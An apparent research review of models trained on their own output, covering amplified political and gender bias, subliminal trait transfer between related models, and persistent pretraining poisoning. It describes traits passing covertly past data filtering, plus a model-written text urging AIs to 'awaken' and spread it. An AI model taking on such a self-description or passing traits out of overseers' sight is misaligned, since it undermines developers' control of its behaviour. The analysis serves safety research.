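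Wang and colleagues changed their conclusions about remedies between versions of their paper. In the first version, they reported that preservation and accumulation, two ways of keeping older data in the training set, controlled both the bias and model collapse. In the version published in 2025, they wrote that the bias persists even when collapse is under control. In a later draft, preservation controlled the bias if the first model had trained on balanced articles, but not if it had trained only on centrist ones.

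Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender bias in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, equally divided among 28 professions, and then on biographies it had written. In some runs it continued a human biography from its first 30 tokens, and in others it wrote a new one after seeing three human examples. They measured bias by having the model choose each person's profession from two options and comparing its accuracy for men and women. The table shows the typical difference across professions, in percentage points.

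| Training text | Each round starts from | Before the loop | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human biographies | Previous model | 13.2 | 12.6 | 12.6 | – |
| Completed biographies | Previous model | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Completed biographies | Same early model | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| New biographies | Previous model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
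| New biographies | Same early model | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

In every run with model text, the gap was larger after one round than before the loop, while with human text it stayed between 11 and 13 points. This is decent evidence that model text increased the bias. The evidence that the bias kept growing is weaker, because with completed biographies and restarts, nearly all of the increase came in the first round, after which the bias persisted.

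Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly protects against bias. The results for completed biographies give this some support, but with new biographies the restarted model ended with the larger gap. The other model's gap may have shrunk only because the model was failing. By the fifth round, it scored 24.6% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, about the same as guessing. Results for single professions also varied a lot. With completed biographies and restarts, the gap for nurses was 8 points in the third round, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth.

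Proskurina and colleagues also argue that bias grows before a model visibly deteriorates. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while the general-knowledge score barely moved. The score fell considerably in later rounds, but it also fell with human text. After four rounds it was 33.8% with completed biographies and 34.6% with human ones, so most of the decline came from repeated training on a small collection. They also report that perplexity improved, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model deteriorated.

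### Why the studies disagree

The disagreement is partly about how large a change must be to count. After the first round of fine-tuning, the right-leaning share in GPT-2's articles rose by 13.9 percentage points, and the largest increase in the gender gap was 7.2 points. Neither change would meet Roe and colleagues' 15-point criterion. A share of articles isn't equivalent to a judge's score, but the comparison suggests that their criterion could miss changes that matter. Most readers would notice if a newspaper's share of right-leaning articles rose from 54% to 68%.

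A trait's origin probably matters more. Both bias studies tracked a tendency that the model already had. GPT-2 favoured right-leaning and centrist text from the start, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gender gap of 10.3 points before it was trained on any of the biographies. Roe and colleagues added new traits, which their models could lose by returning to their earlier behaviour.

However, if the prior is the model's original behaviour, drift towards it can't explain all of the growth, because the right-leaning share rose well above the 46.8% that GPT-2 started with. The most likely additional cause is that Wang and colleagues generated the text deterministically. This can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, as with the model that labelled every ambiguous person a nurse. The biographies are harder to explain this way, because the model sampled them at random, at a temperature of 0.9.

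Model size may matter too. Both bias studies used models with at most half a billion parameters, while Roe and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion. Researchers could separate most of these explanations by starting with a bias already present in a large model and running the loop several times with random generation and several times with deterministic generation.

### Traits in text that doesn't mention them

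In all of these loops, a reader could see the trait in the text that was passed on. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait can also pass from one model to another through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. This happens only if the two models share a starting point.

A calculation for one small training step suggests why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that a student model has the initial parameters θ₀, and that its teacher has the same parameters plus a small change Δ, which gave it the trait. The student takes one step of size η on text that the teacher wrote in answer to any set of prompts. To a first approximation, the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's change is

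$$\Delta\cdot(\text{student's step})\approx\eta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta_0}}\left[\bigl(\Delta\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_{\theta_0}(x)\bigr)^2\right]\ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so on average the student's parameters never move against the teacher's change, whatever the text is about. The parameters that produce the trait also slightly affect how the model writes about other things, and the student picks up those slight effects. If the student had started from different parameters, the same change could have a different effect on its behavior, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The result applies to the parameters as a whole, so it doesn't prove that any particular trait will grow.

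Deleting every document that shows a trait may therefore not stop the trait from spreading between closely related models. But subliminal learning doesn't by itself imply amplification. Training makes the student more like the teacher, and this effect weakens as the two become alike. In the restarted loops run by Roe and colleagues, the models had the shared starting point that subliminal learning needs, but most of the traits still decayed or persisted.

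### Text in which an AI describes itself

Model-generated text can also describe AI systems, and a later model might treat such a description as a guide to its own behaviour. Some of the bliss documents contain such descriptions. In one, written by a Qwen3 model, the narrator is an AI that remembers awakening inside a computer and asks readers to share the text so that other AIs will awaken too.

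If someone posted such documents online, a later model could learn from them both a style and an idea of what AI systems are like. In the document loops, bliss usually faded or stayed level, but it grew stronger in five cases. Roe and colleagues tested those models by having them continue documents, so the results don't show how much of the trait would remain after a developer trained the model to be a chat assistant.

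Such training may not remove everything. Roe and colleagues cite *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), in which Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in pretraining can be hard to remove afterwards. They also cite work by Betley and colleagues (2025) showing that fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave much more broadly. A successor trained on text that shows one narrow fault could therefore misbehave in other ways too, even if the original trait doesn't grow stronger.
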